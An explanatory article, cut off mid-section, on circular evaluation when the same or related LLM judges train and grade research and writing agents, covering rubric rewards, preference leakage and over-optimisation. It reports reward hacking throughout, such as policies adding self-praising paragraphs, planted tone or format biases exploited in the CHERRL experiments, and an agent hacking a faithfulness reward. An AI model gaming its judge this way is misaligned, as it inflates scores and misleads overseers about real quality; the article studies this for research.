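# When language-model judges both train and grade research and writing agents

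## How a judge comes to train an agent and then grade it

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text or compare two texts. Developers of AI agents that write research reports, reviews and stories use judges' scores during training to determine which drafts the learning algorithm favours. After training, a judge's scores on a benchmark are often the main evidence that the agent has improved. If the same model or a closely related one provides both sets of scores, a rise can mean that the agent writes better, that it has learned to satisfy this particular judge, or both, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

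A deep-research agent is a language model that searches for and reads sources over many steps, then writes a long report with citations. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four parts: the agent breaks the question into smaller queries, gathers and filters material from the web and other tools, keeps a working memory of what it has found, and writes an answer that cites its sources. A writing agent searches less or not at all, and produces a story, an essay or a review of a paper.

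### Why no program can check the work

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a higher reward more likely. This is simplest when a program can compute the reward, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known one or running tests on code. It is also simple for agents that only look up facts, because a developer can compare a short answer with a stored one. For long reports, Shi and colleagues list different criteria: accuracy in detail, citations that support the claims, a coherent structure, and coverage of the key points. Two good reports on the same question may share hardly a sentence, so a developer can't grade a report by matching it to a stored one.

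Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, a paper about an open deep-research agent of that name, add two difficulties. The questions themselves often leave open what a good answer would contain, and checking one may take recent material that no model has memorised. Training on short answers is a poor substitute. In their comparison Search-R1-7B, an open agent that had learned from short factual questions, averaged 14.9 points on four long-report benchmarks, while Qwen3-8B, a general model with search tools and no further training, averaged 31.9. (The two start from different base models, and one of the benchmarks also counts citations, which Search-R1 does not produce.)

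### From a prompt to a reward

Developers instead use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria against which a judge checks a text. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. According to the paper, developers first used rubrics to evaluate finished models, then turned them into training rewards once it became clear that open-ended tasks had no automatic test of correctness.

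DR Tulu's training shows the loop from end to end. The policy, which is the model in training, receives a question and writes eight reports on it, each after its own searches. The training judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, then reads each report against one criterion at a time. Its prompt contains the question, the report and the criterion, and asks for a score from 0 to 2 on that criterion alone. The training code halves this score, which gives a verdict *v* of 0, 0.5 or 1, and combines the verdicts into a weighted average:

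$$R = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k v_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion, and the sums run over all the criteria for that question. If a rubric also includes faults with negative weights, Shao and colleagues divide by the sum of the positive weights only.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the same formula with yes-or-no verdicts. One of their training questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Three of its seven criteria are that the answer applies the standard dosing formula (essential, weight 1.0), recommends about 150 mEq over the four hours (essential, 1.0), and explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first (important, 0.7). On these three alone, an answer that applies the formula and gives the explanation but doesn't commit to a dose earns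 (1.0 + 0.7) / 2.7, or 0.63, while one that also recommends the right dose earns 1. Gunjal and colleagues also showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10, which did somewhat better overall than the weighted sum.

Usually a language model writes the criteria as well. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o derive them from reference answers. For DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues used models of the GPT-4.1 line, which wrote criteria from search results and kept adding more during training after comparing the policy's latest reports. Anything the criteria leave out does not affect the rubric score. DR Tulu's judge sees no sources when it applies the rubric, so a false sentence that no criterion covers does not lower the report's score at this stage. A separate citation reward, in which a judge compares claims with the passages they cite, partly addresses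 this problem. Shao and colleagues switched it off after 650 updates because it slowed training and seemed no longer needed, then switched it on again at update 3,350 because citation performance had dropped.

The update uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm introduced by the company DeepSeek. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each report's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The policy then becomes more likely to write like the reports with positive results and less likely to write like the others. For example, rewards of 1.00, 0.74, 0.63 and 0.37 become 1.39, 0.25, −0.25 and −1.39. Only a report's reward relative to the rest of its group matters, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason GRPO is often run with many samples per question.

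### The judge at the other end

After 4,000 such updates, Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on four benchmarks, each with its own questions and with rubrics that people had written or verified. Language models also graded the answers on these benchmarks. Below, "grading judge" means the judge whose scores a developer reports as the result. The "before" column shows the model's scores after it learned to imitate example reports and before any reinforcement learning.

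| Benchmark | Grading judge | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (scientific literature) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3 | 88.3 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | not named | 38.1 | 52.8 | 14.7 |
| ResearchQA (scholarly questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 68.5 | 75.7 | 7.2 |
| DeepResearchBench (general) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0 | 45.4 | 6.4 |

On ResearchQA, the same judge that trained the agent also grades it. This is circular evaluation, meaning that the grading signal is not independent of the training signal. Using the same model is the plainest form, but a grading judge can also be related to the training signal through its model family, criteria or data. Shao and colleagues warn that a policy may learn the preferences of its training judge. They add that their benchmarks use different judges, which is true of the two that Gemini grades but not of ResearchQA. The gain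 on ResearchQA is among the smaller ones, but the benchmarks differ in questions, rubrics and scales, so the table cannot show what the shared judge contributed.

Language models are used as judges largely because human experts would take too long. DR Tulu's training run had 4,000 updates, each with 32 questions and eight reports per question. That makes about a million reports, each with several verdicts. An expert who spent half an hour on each report would need about 500,000 hours. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) make the same case about evaluating search engines, where human assessors need coordination, training and time, while a language model labels documents almost at once.

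The argument from cost is weaker for grading than for training. DeepResearchBench has 100 questions, and the part of ResearchQA that Shao and colleagues used has 776, so experts could read one agent's reports on all of them. But the main comparison in *DR Tulu* covers 21 systems, and a new score is comparable with older ones only if the benchmark's usual judge assigns it. ResearchQA's usual judge is GPT-4.1-mini, so a team that happens to use the same cheap model to judge its training outputs gets a circular evaluation.

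### Three ways for judges and experts to differ

Suppose a judge and a panel of experts score the same reports out of 100, first the untrained model's and then the trained model's. The numbers are invented.

| | Judge | Experts | Judge minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Trained model | 75 | 53 | 22 |
| Gain | 15 | 3 | 12 |

A *level gap* is the difference between the judge's score and the experts' score for the same work. It is 10 points for the untrained model and 22 for the trained one. A level gap does not necessarily distort a comparison. For example, an examiner who adds ten marks to every paper still ranks the candidates correctly and preserves the differences between their marks.

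A *ranking disagreement* is a pair of systems that the judge and the experts rank in opposite order. The table contains none, since the judge and the experts both prefer the trained model. Adding a rival agent that the judge scores at 70 and the experts at 58 would create one, because the judge would rank it below the trained model and the experts would rank it above.

The *gain gap* is the gain in the judge's scores minus the gain in the experts' scores, on a common scale. If the judge's scores rise by 15 and the experts' scores rise by 3, the gain gap is 12, and most of the improvement in the judge's scores does not appear in the experts' scores.

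The relation between a level gap and a gain gap takes one line of algebra. Write the judge's score *J* as the experts' score *E* plus a bias *b*, with 0 for the untrained model and 1 for the trained one:

$$(J_1 - J_0) - (E_1 - E_0) = b_1 - b_0$$

If the bias is the same before and after training, it cancels out of the gain. A judge that was 10 points too generous both times would give 60 and 63, a gain of 3, which matches the experts' gain. In the table the bias grows from 10 to 22, and that growth accounts for the whole gain gap. Measuring a judge's generosity towards untrained models, however carefully, is therefore not enough to predict the gain gap. A correct ranking doesn't guarantee an accurate gain either, since the judge in the table ranks the two models in the same order as the experts but overstates the improvement fivefold.

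If a judge adds ten points to every report in a group, GRPO's update does not change, because the group's average also rises by ten. A bias can steer the policy only if it favours some reports, such as longer ones, over others in the group. Each update then makes the favoured kind more common, so the bias grows with training. This is the root cause of over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a rising reward still means better work.

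### A shared judge can still report a real gain

Dietz and colleagues measured a level gap and a ranking disagreement under circular evaluation, using search engines rather than report writers. They took the 60 best entries from the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. They reordered each entry's results using existing grades from Umbrela, a tool that prompts a language model to grade documents for relevance. Then they scored the new orders with NDCG, once using Umbrela's grades and once using those of human assessors. NDCG runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top.

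Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by Umbrela's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human grades, a gap of more than 0.2. The share of system pairs that the two sets of grades ranked in opposite order rose from roughly 8% on the original entries to 18% after the re-ordering. Among the top 20 systems, where a researcher claiming a new best system needs the order to be right, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) fell to 0.44, which means about 28% of pairs were ranked in opposite order.

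Yet re-ordering the search results with Umbrela also improved them according to the human assessors' grades. Dietz and colleagues recommend that developers use such evaluators inside their systems, but they oppose grading those systems with the same evaluator afterwards. Their demonstration is an extreme case because it sorts documents by the same grades that are then used to score them, whereas a policy in training has to learn its judge's tendencies from rewards.

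In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both as the training judge and as the grading judge on HealthBench, although physicians had written the benchmark's criteria. Their best method scored up to 31% higher there, in relative terms, than training on a bare 1-to-10 rating from a judge. As a check, they also tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A program reads the chosen letter and calls on a language model only if it cannot find one, so a judge's preferences in prose can hardly affect the score. The rubric-trained policies still beat the model they had started from, and the best method beat the bare rating by up to 7%, so the training had taught them something about science. This result does not show how much of the 31% reflects real improvement, because the policies tested on HealthBench had trained on medical questions and GPT-4o-mini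 was the only grader there.

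## The ways a grading judge can be related to the training signal

*Rubrics as Rewards* used GPT-4o-mini both to give the rewards and to grade the result, an overlap that is clear from the set-up. Other overlaps are harder to spot. A grading judge can be the next version of the training judge under a new name. It can come from another company but apply the same rubric that shaped the rewards. It can also belong to the same model family as the model that wrote the examples the agent learned from. Any of these links can make a judge's bias grow during training and so open a gain gap, but the evidence on the size of these effects is uneven.

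### The same model in both roles

Dietz and colleagues used Umbrela's grades both to re-order search results and to score the new order. Before the re-ordering, one of the 60 entries already used an LLM evaluator internally. That entry scored 0.81 with Umbrela's grades and 0.63 with human grades. This result comes from a single system that ranks documents, so it gives no estimate for an agent that writes prose.

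Judges of prose can also show self-preference, a tendency to score their own outputs, or those of their model family, higher than their quality warrants. Dietz and colleagues attribute this to likelihood, since a language model tends to give higher scores to text that resembles what it would have generated. They report that at Valence, a company that offers AI coaching to employees, self-preference inflated estimates of the coaching's effectiveness compared with human assessments. Valence now uses separate models to generate and to score, and calibrates the scoring against human labels.

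In most training runs, the policy and the judge are different models. Self-preference then matters only if the policy picks up the judge's habits.

### How a judge's preferences reach another model

One route is through training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, consider three models: a generator *G* that writes training examples, a student that learns from them, and a judge *J* that scores the student's answers *y*. Preference leakage occurs when the judge's score is inflated because the judge is related to the generator:

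$$\mathbb{E}[S_J(y)] > \mathbb{E}[S_{J'}(y)], \qquad J \sim G, \quad J' \not\sim G$$

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a judge can be related to a generator. The two can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, because a developer fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs. Or they can belong to the same family, as different sizes or versions of GPT do.

The inequality also holds when *J* simply scores more generously than *J′*. The experiments avoid this problem by having judges compare answers instead of scoring them, since a generous judge can't let both answers win. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The three large models then chose between the students' answers to questions from two benchmarks, 500 from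 Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0.

Write $W_{ij}$ for the share of comparisons that student *i* wins when model *j* is the judge. The preference leakage score for two models then simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-W_{ij}}{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-W_{ji}}{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}\right)$$

If both judges give each student the same win rate, the score is zero, however good or bad the students are. If each judge instead picks its own student 62% of the time, and the other judge picks that student 38% of the time, the score is 24%.

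That is close to what happened with GPT-4o and Gemini. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the pair scored 23.6% when the students were copies of Mistral-7B and 27.9% when they were copies of Qwen-2.5-14B. With Mistral and Qwen students respectively, the Llama and Gemini pair scored 16.4% and 21.9%, and the GPT-4o and Llama pair scored close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%.

All these students learned by imitation. A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues is more informative about agents trained on judges' rewards. They had GPT-4o and Gemini choose the better of two answers to each prompt, then trained students on the choices with DPO (direct preference optimisation), a method that makes the preferred answer more likely. The large models acted as training judges and wrote none of the answers, and the leakage score dropped from 23.6% with imitation to 5.2%. When the students were given a few of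 the large models' answers as examples in the prompt instead of being trained on them, the score was −2.7%.

The 5.2% is the closest these experiments come to measuring the harm from using one model for both training and grading, and it is modest. It comes from one pair of models and from training on a fixed set of choices. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores new drafts throughout training, often for thousands of updates, which gives the policy many more chances to learn what the judge rewards. The harm could therefore be larger for agents trained this way.

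### What the related judge responds to

Earlier work found that LLM judges prefer their own text and can recognise it. Li and colleagues tested whether a judge can also recognise text by its own student, and found that judges did about as well as guessing. But a small classifier learned to tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students did carry a trace of their teachers.

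Much of the bias comes from the style and formatting of the answers. In a later run, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove their style but keep their content. The bias score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes had less effect, lowering the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%. The bias was also weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on programming and writing. This is a problem for research reports, because a judge has to weigh their structure and presentation as well as their facts.

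None of these scores involves human judgement, but a further test does. Li and colleagues collected comparisons that people had already decided and in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as the open model Vicuna. The judge could err by choosing the student's answer when people preferred the other, or by rejecting it when people preferred it. The rate of the first error was 17.8 percentage points higher than the rate of the second. Prompting the judge to avoid the bias left the difference at 18.3, while a statistical correction fitted on separate data reduced it to 7.3. Paraphrasing the answers did not help either (18.7), which fits poorly with the results on style. An unrelated judge might also have overrated these answers, so the full 17.8 points can't be attributed to the relationship.

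The effect looks small on a public leaderboard. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, while LMArena ranks models by human votes. AlpacaEval 2.0 placed three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 positions higher than LMArena did, and placed the GPT-4 judge one position higher.

### Siblings, successors and descendants

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data. The table gives their leakage scores for students based on Mistral-7B.

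| Relationship of judge to data writer | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Data writer had learned from the judge; same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Data writer had learned from the judge; new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

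Learning from a judge's outputs, even indirectly, mattered more than coming from the same developer. In the two inheritance rows, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers wrote new answers, which were then used to train a fresh Mistral model. The judge's preferences were almost as strong after this extra step. If an open model has learned from GPT-4o, a developer could therefore train only on that model's outputs, grade with GPT-4o, and have a strong link to the judge without any OpenAI model in the training code. Outsiders will rarely be able to trace such links, since most developers do not disclose their training data. The low score for the older series is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weaker model and its choices may be noisier.

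Whether this kind of leakage distorts a reported gain depends on the baseline. If an agent first imitates example reports and is then trained with reinforcement learning, any bias it picked up from the examples already affects its score before reinforcement learning. To the extent that the bias stays constant, it cancels out when the gain from reinforcement learning is calculated. It would still inflate the agent's score relative to systems that learned from other examples.

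Two published training pipelines contain examples of siblings and successors. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a search agent trained on short factual questions. Part of the agent's reward came from a program that checked its final answer, and part came from a judge that decided whether its reasoning took account of the documents it had just retrieved, which the paper calls information-think faithfulness. To build this training judge, Zhou and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples, then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 24,000 of them to give the same verdicts more cheaply.

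Zhou and colleagues trained an agent with rewards from a Qwen model and used the same model to score its faithfulness, which is the simplest form of circular evaluation. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 0.608 to 0.697. They write that their evaluation is designed to mitigate circularity, because the held-out judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is not the model that labelled the examples. This is correct only for the part of the paper that examines agents built by others.

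Claude 4.5 Sonnet would not have been a very independent judge anyway. On 3,000 test cases for this task, it matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's earlier verdicts 91.5% of the time, almost as often as a second run of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did (92.0%).

One of the paper's authors labelled 100 cases and agreed with the Qwen judge on 91 of them. But those cases came from an agent that had not yet trained on the faithfulness reward, so they don't measure how the judge's error changed during that training, which is what a gain gap depends on. Training did improve exact-match accuracy, which a program computes without a judge, from 0.431 to 0.447. In another run, which applied the faithfulness reward from the start of training, faithfulness reached 0.766 while accuracy stayed at 0.433. Zhou and colleagues describe this as the model learning to hack the reward.

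Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, used two judges from the same model family. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the rewards, and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they call a proxy for human judgement, graded the results. Both judges compared a short answer with a stored correct one. They agreed on 1,148 of 1,176 answers (97.62%). Wan and colleagues checked the 28 disagreements by hand and found Flash-Lite wrong in 15 and Flash wrong in 13.

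This supports their conclusion that the cheap model judges about as well as the expensive one. It is much weaker evidence that either can stand in for a person, because a mistake that both models make counts as agreement and would never appear among the 28 cases. Wan and colleagues also inspected 100 randomly chosen verdicts by Flash, a check that could reveal shared mistakes, and found strong agreement. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide which faulty questions to remove from the training and test data, and a Gemini Flash-Lite model to read web pages for the agent.

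Even so, the family link probably did little harm here. Wan and colleagues also tested whether an even cheaper model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, would work as the training judge, and kept Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. The scores showed no clear difference. If the grader had been rewarding habits peculiar to Gemini, the agent trained with the Gemini judge should have scored higher. The grader only had to check whether a short answer matched the reference, which left little room for such habits to affect the score. Wan and colleagues caution that rewards would be much harder to assign for more abstract questions, which have many possible answers of varying quality.

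### Shared prompts and criteria

Two judges from different companies can still be closely linked if they apply the same rubric. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison between the effects of sharing a company and sharing a rubric, although it evaluates agents and does not train any. The project used language models to derive 8,160 yes-or-no checkpoints for 99 types of report from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports. For example, one checkpoint for reports on oil and gas producers is whether the report names comparable firms. A report that gives an industry average instead gets no credit for that part of the analysis.

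Wang and colleagues had two judges grade reports written by ten language models running as deep-research agents. They disclose that one judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, is also one of the ten models, and that the other, GPT-6-luna, belongs to the same GPT family as the models that built the criteria. All ten agents also used GPT-5 to extract content from web pages. Wang and colleagues say that using both judges shows how sensitive the grades are to these overlaps but cannot rule out family bias.

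With the same checkpoints, the two judges ranked the agents very similarly. Kendall's tau was 0.87, which means they disagreed on the order of about three of the 45 pairs. Wang and colleagues then restricted the criteria for each task to the questions that a single expert report had addressed. Completeness scores rose by 10.5 points, and tau between the restricted and full rankings was only 0.60, which means about nine pairs switched order. In this project, the choice of criteria changed the ranking more than the choice of judge did, although part of the change may be noise because the restricted version had fewer questions. If a developer trains on a rubric and then hires another company's model to grade with the same rubric, the shared rubric may still tie the grades to the training signal more strongly than a shared judge would.

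Even secret criteria may not be independent of the training signal. Dietz and colleagues point out that a human-written grading rubric hidden from the system protects an evaluation only as long as a language model cannot guess it, because an agent can write to obvious criteria without having seen them. They suggest having a model predict the hidden criteria, then regrading with the predictions to see how much the rankings change.

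Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, remove the separation between writer, judge and criteria altogether. In their training framework, SCORE, a single model with a single set of weights takes turns at two roles. As evaluator it selects grading dimensions from a pool and decides how much each should count. As solver it researches the question and writes several reports. Then it becomes the evaluator again, may search for further evidence, and scores each report *r*:

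$$R(r) = a(r)\left(1 + \sum_j w_j s_j(r)\right)$$

Here *a* is a score for the report's overall validity, $s_j$ is its score on dimension *j*, and $w_j$ is the weight of that dimension. A report with no validity scores zero overall, whatever its scores on the other dimensions.

The evaluator also learns, but from a different reward, which is higher when the solver's reports on the same question reach similar conclusions. Zhu and colleagues say explicitly that this reward measures stability, not correctness. Criteria that lead the model to the same wrong conclusion every time would receive as high a reward as criteria that always lead it to the right one.

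Zhu and colleagues merge the roles of writer and evaluator because models that write better reports also tend to be better evaluators, and because a fixed judge stops giving useful feedback once the writer has caught up with it. The correlation across models is a reasonable motive for training both skills together, but it does not show that a model can catch its own mistakes, since the false belief that produced a sentence is still there when the model grades it. As safeguards, a fixed outside controller limits which dimensions the evaluator may choose and how it must check evidence, a verifier discards invalid rewards, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference version. New evidence from a search could also correct a false belief. But a rising reward in such a system is especially hard to interpret, because each update can change both the writer and the standard,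 and separating the two effects requires a grader outside the loop.

### Errors that different developers' models share

A grading judge is least related to the training signal when it comes from another developer and was not used in training. Dietz and colleagues recommend reserving a model family for evaluation, but warn that its bias may persist even then because different developers train on overlapping text.

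The leakage scores for GPT-4o and Llama are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. A score near zero means that the two judges gave the students nearly the same win rates. That could happen because neither judge favoured its own student, or because both liked the same features in both students' answers, since the score measures only differences between judges. Every large score in the experiment involved Gemini, so its preferences may have differed from those of the other two. Someone who trained on GPT-4o's outputs and checked the result with Llama would have had a cross-family judge whose preferences were hardly distinguishable from GPT-4o's.

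*RubricAtlas* has more direct evidence, because a person graded some of the same material. The first author, a graduate student in finance, judged 300 checkpoints without seeing the models' verdicts. The student agreed with the DeepSeek judge on 74.3% of them and with the GPT judge on 71.7%. If the two judges disagreed with the student independently, they should agree with each other about 61% of the time (0.743 × 0.717 for cases where both match the student, plus 0.257 × 0.283 for cases where both differ).

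In Wang and colleagues' study, two judges from different companies agreed with each other more than either agreed with the human reader, a student. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.71 between the two judges, while their kappas with the student were 0.49 and 0.43. A kappa of 0.71 means the judges gave the same answer at least 71% of the time, and about 85% of the time if both answered "yes" half the time.

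The comparison is rough. The 300 checkpoints are a sample, while the kappa of 0.71 comes from all the verdicts the judges had in common. The only human annotator may have been wrong in some of the cases where the judges agreed. The judges also used the same criteria and instructions, which could produce matching verdicts without any similarity in training. To separate these explanations, several financial experts would have to grade the same checkpoints, and the judges would have to regrade them under independently written instructions.

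## How training turns a judge's errors into higher scores

A bias that the training judge and the grading judge share distorts a reported gain only if it grows during training. Why it grows is easiest to see from the score of a single report:

$$s = q + b + \varepsilon$$

Here *q* is the report's true quality, *b* is again the judge's bias, and *ε* is noise, which would change if the judge rescored the same report. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition to define reward hacking as a rise in average bias during training while average quality stays flat or falls.

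Random error in a judge's scores can decide which of several drafts scores highest. But this error doesn't depend on the text, so the policy cannot learn to reproduce it, and it averages out over many drafts. A bias raises scores more consistently because it depends on features the policy can learn to repeat, such as a phrase, a layout or a confident closing paragraph.

### Two rounds of selection

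Suppose a policy's basic report is worth 50 points. In half of its reports, the policy checks claims against sources, which makes the report 10 points better. One report in five ends with a paragraph about how thorough the research was, which adds nothing to quality but earns 6 points from the judge. The two features occur independently, and the example ignores noise, so every report scores 50, 56, 60 or 66.

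In each round the policy writes four drafts per question, the judge picks the one with the highest score, and training produces a new policy that writes like the winners. (GRPO shifts the probabilities a little at a time and uses all the drafts, but it pushes in the same direction.) At the start, 10% of drafts have both features. At least one of four drafts will be of this kind with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so 34% of the winners have both features. The same calculation for the other kinds of draft, repeated for a second round, gives these averages:

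| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that check their claims | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| Drafts with the self-praising paragraph | 20% | 38% | 81% |
| Average quality | 55.0 | 59.4 | 60.0 |
| Average bias | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Judge's average score | 56.2 | 61.7 | 64.9 |

In the first round, 4.4 of the 5.5 points gained came from better quality. In the second, 2.6 of the 3.2 points came from the judge's bias. The judge applied the same standard in both rounds, but after the first, the agent checked its claims in nearly every draft. Claim-checking therefore rarely separated winners from losers, and the judge usually chose the draft with the self-praising paragraph.

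Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, state a general rule for this. If quality and the judge's error *e* are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a draft with score *s* is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[q] + (s - \mathbb{E}[s])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

The fraction is the share of a draft's lead over the average that reflects real quality. If the judge's error varies as much across drafts as quality does, half of the lead is real. The example's numbers are not normally distributed, but the rule still fits the first round well. Quality makes up 81% of the variance at the start and 80% of the gain.

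If a grading judge scores the policy before and after the two rounds and also gives 6 points for the paragraph, the measured gain is 8.7, although quality rose by only 5.0. With a judge that gives 2 points for the paragraph, the measured gain is 6.2, and with one that gives nothing, it is the true 5.0. The gain gap depends on how much the grading judge rewards the habits that training has spread. A judge from another company narrows the gap only to the extent that it rewards those habits less.

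Quality never falls in this version, but a small change makes it fall. Suppose the paragraph displaces a further finding, lowering quality by 3 points, while the judge's bias adds 9 points to the score. The net effect on the score is still 6 points, so the winners and the judge's average scores stay the same. But average quality now rises from 54.4 to 58.2 in the first round and falls to 57.6 in the second. The judge's average score rises by 3.2 points in that second round, so this is a small example of over-optimisation.

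### The rise and fall measured in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then all at OpenAI, measured this pattern before LLM judges with rubrics were common. They used reward models, which are language models trained to give higher scores to the answers people would prefer. Measuring true quality throughout training would have taken too many human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold-standard model.

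They plotted the gold score against the distance *d* between the optimised policy and the starting one. This is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the policy's outputs have changed. The starting policy has a gold score of 0. Two formulas fitted the results, one for picking the best of *n* answers and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

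The constant *α* governs the early rise in the gold score, and *β* governs how soon it turns down. With best-of-*n*, the formula puts the peak at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and the gold score returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the whole gain is lost at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the later results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so the gold score fell more slowly. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

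The variance rule cannot explain the fall, because under that rule a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer described a tornado and scored 0.90 with the proxy but −0.34 with the gold model. Among 30,000, the top answer was a sentence about potholes that let water in and damage vehicles. It scored 0.95 with the proxy and 0.55 with the gold model, so even the gold model rated it above the correct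 answer. Single questions like this one don't follow the average curve closely.

The main limit of the experiment is that its gold standard was itself a model, so the curves measure how far a proxy departs from another model. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, the experiment counts that error as quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be correlated across reward models, and that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. Later work has mostly kept a model as the gold standard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's comparisons as the gold score. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with rubric rewards, as a second judge's score peaked and then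 fell while the training judge's score kept rising.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

With an ordinary judge, nobody can observe *b* separately from *q*. Wang, Hao and colleagues got around this by adding a bias of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, has two judges, both running on the open model Qwen3.5-27B. The clean judge scores an answer against its rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. The biased judge only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature, and returns 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The training reward is

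$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b_{\text{target}}$$

so the feature is worth half the full range of the rubric score.

The four features were particular words, a warm or well-wishing tone, self-praise, and a fixed format such as a rigid three-part structure. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen3-4B, with one planted bias at a time on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and on the medical questions of HealthBench. The policy came to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and task set.

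They defined the onset of exploitation as the first training step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature both passed set thresholds. Each answer earns either the full bonus or none, so the average bonus reached its thresholds when 16% to 24% of all answers earned it. Twelve combinations of thresholds gave a range of onset steps for each run, and they used the most frequent one as the official onset.

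| Task | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Wording | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Wording | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio in the last column is the authors' explanation for the spread from 68 to 478. Let $p_1$ be the share of successful answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) that had the feature during the first 60 steps, and $p_0$ the same share for unsuccessful answers. The ratio is then

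$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p_1\,(1-p_0)}{p_0\,(1-p_1)}$$

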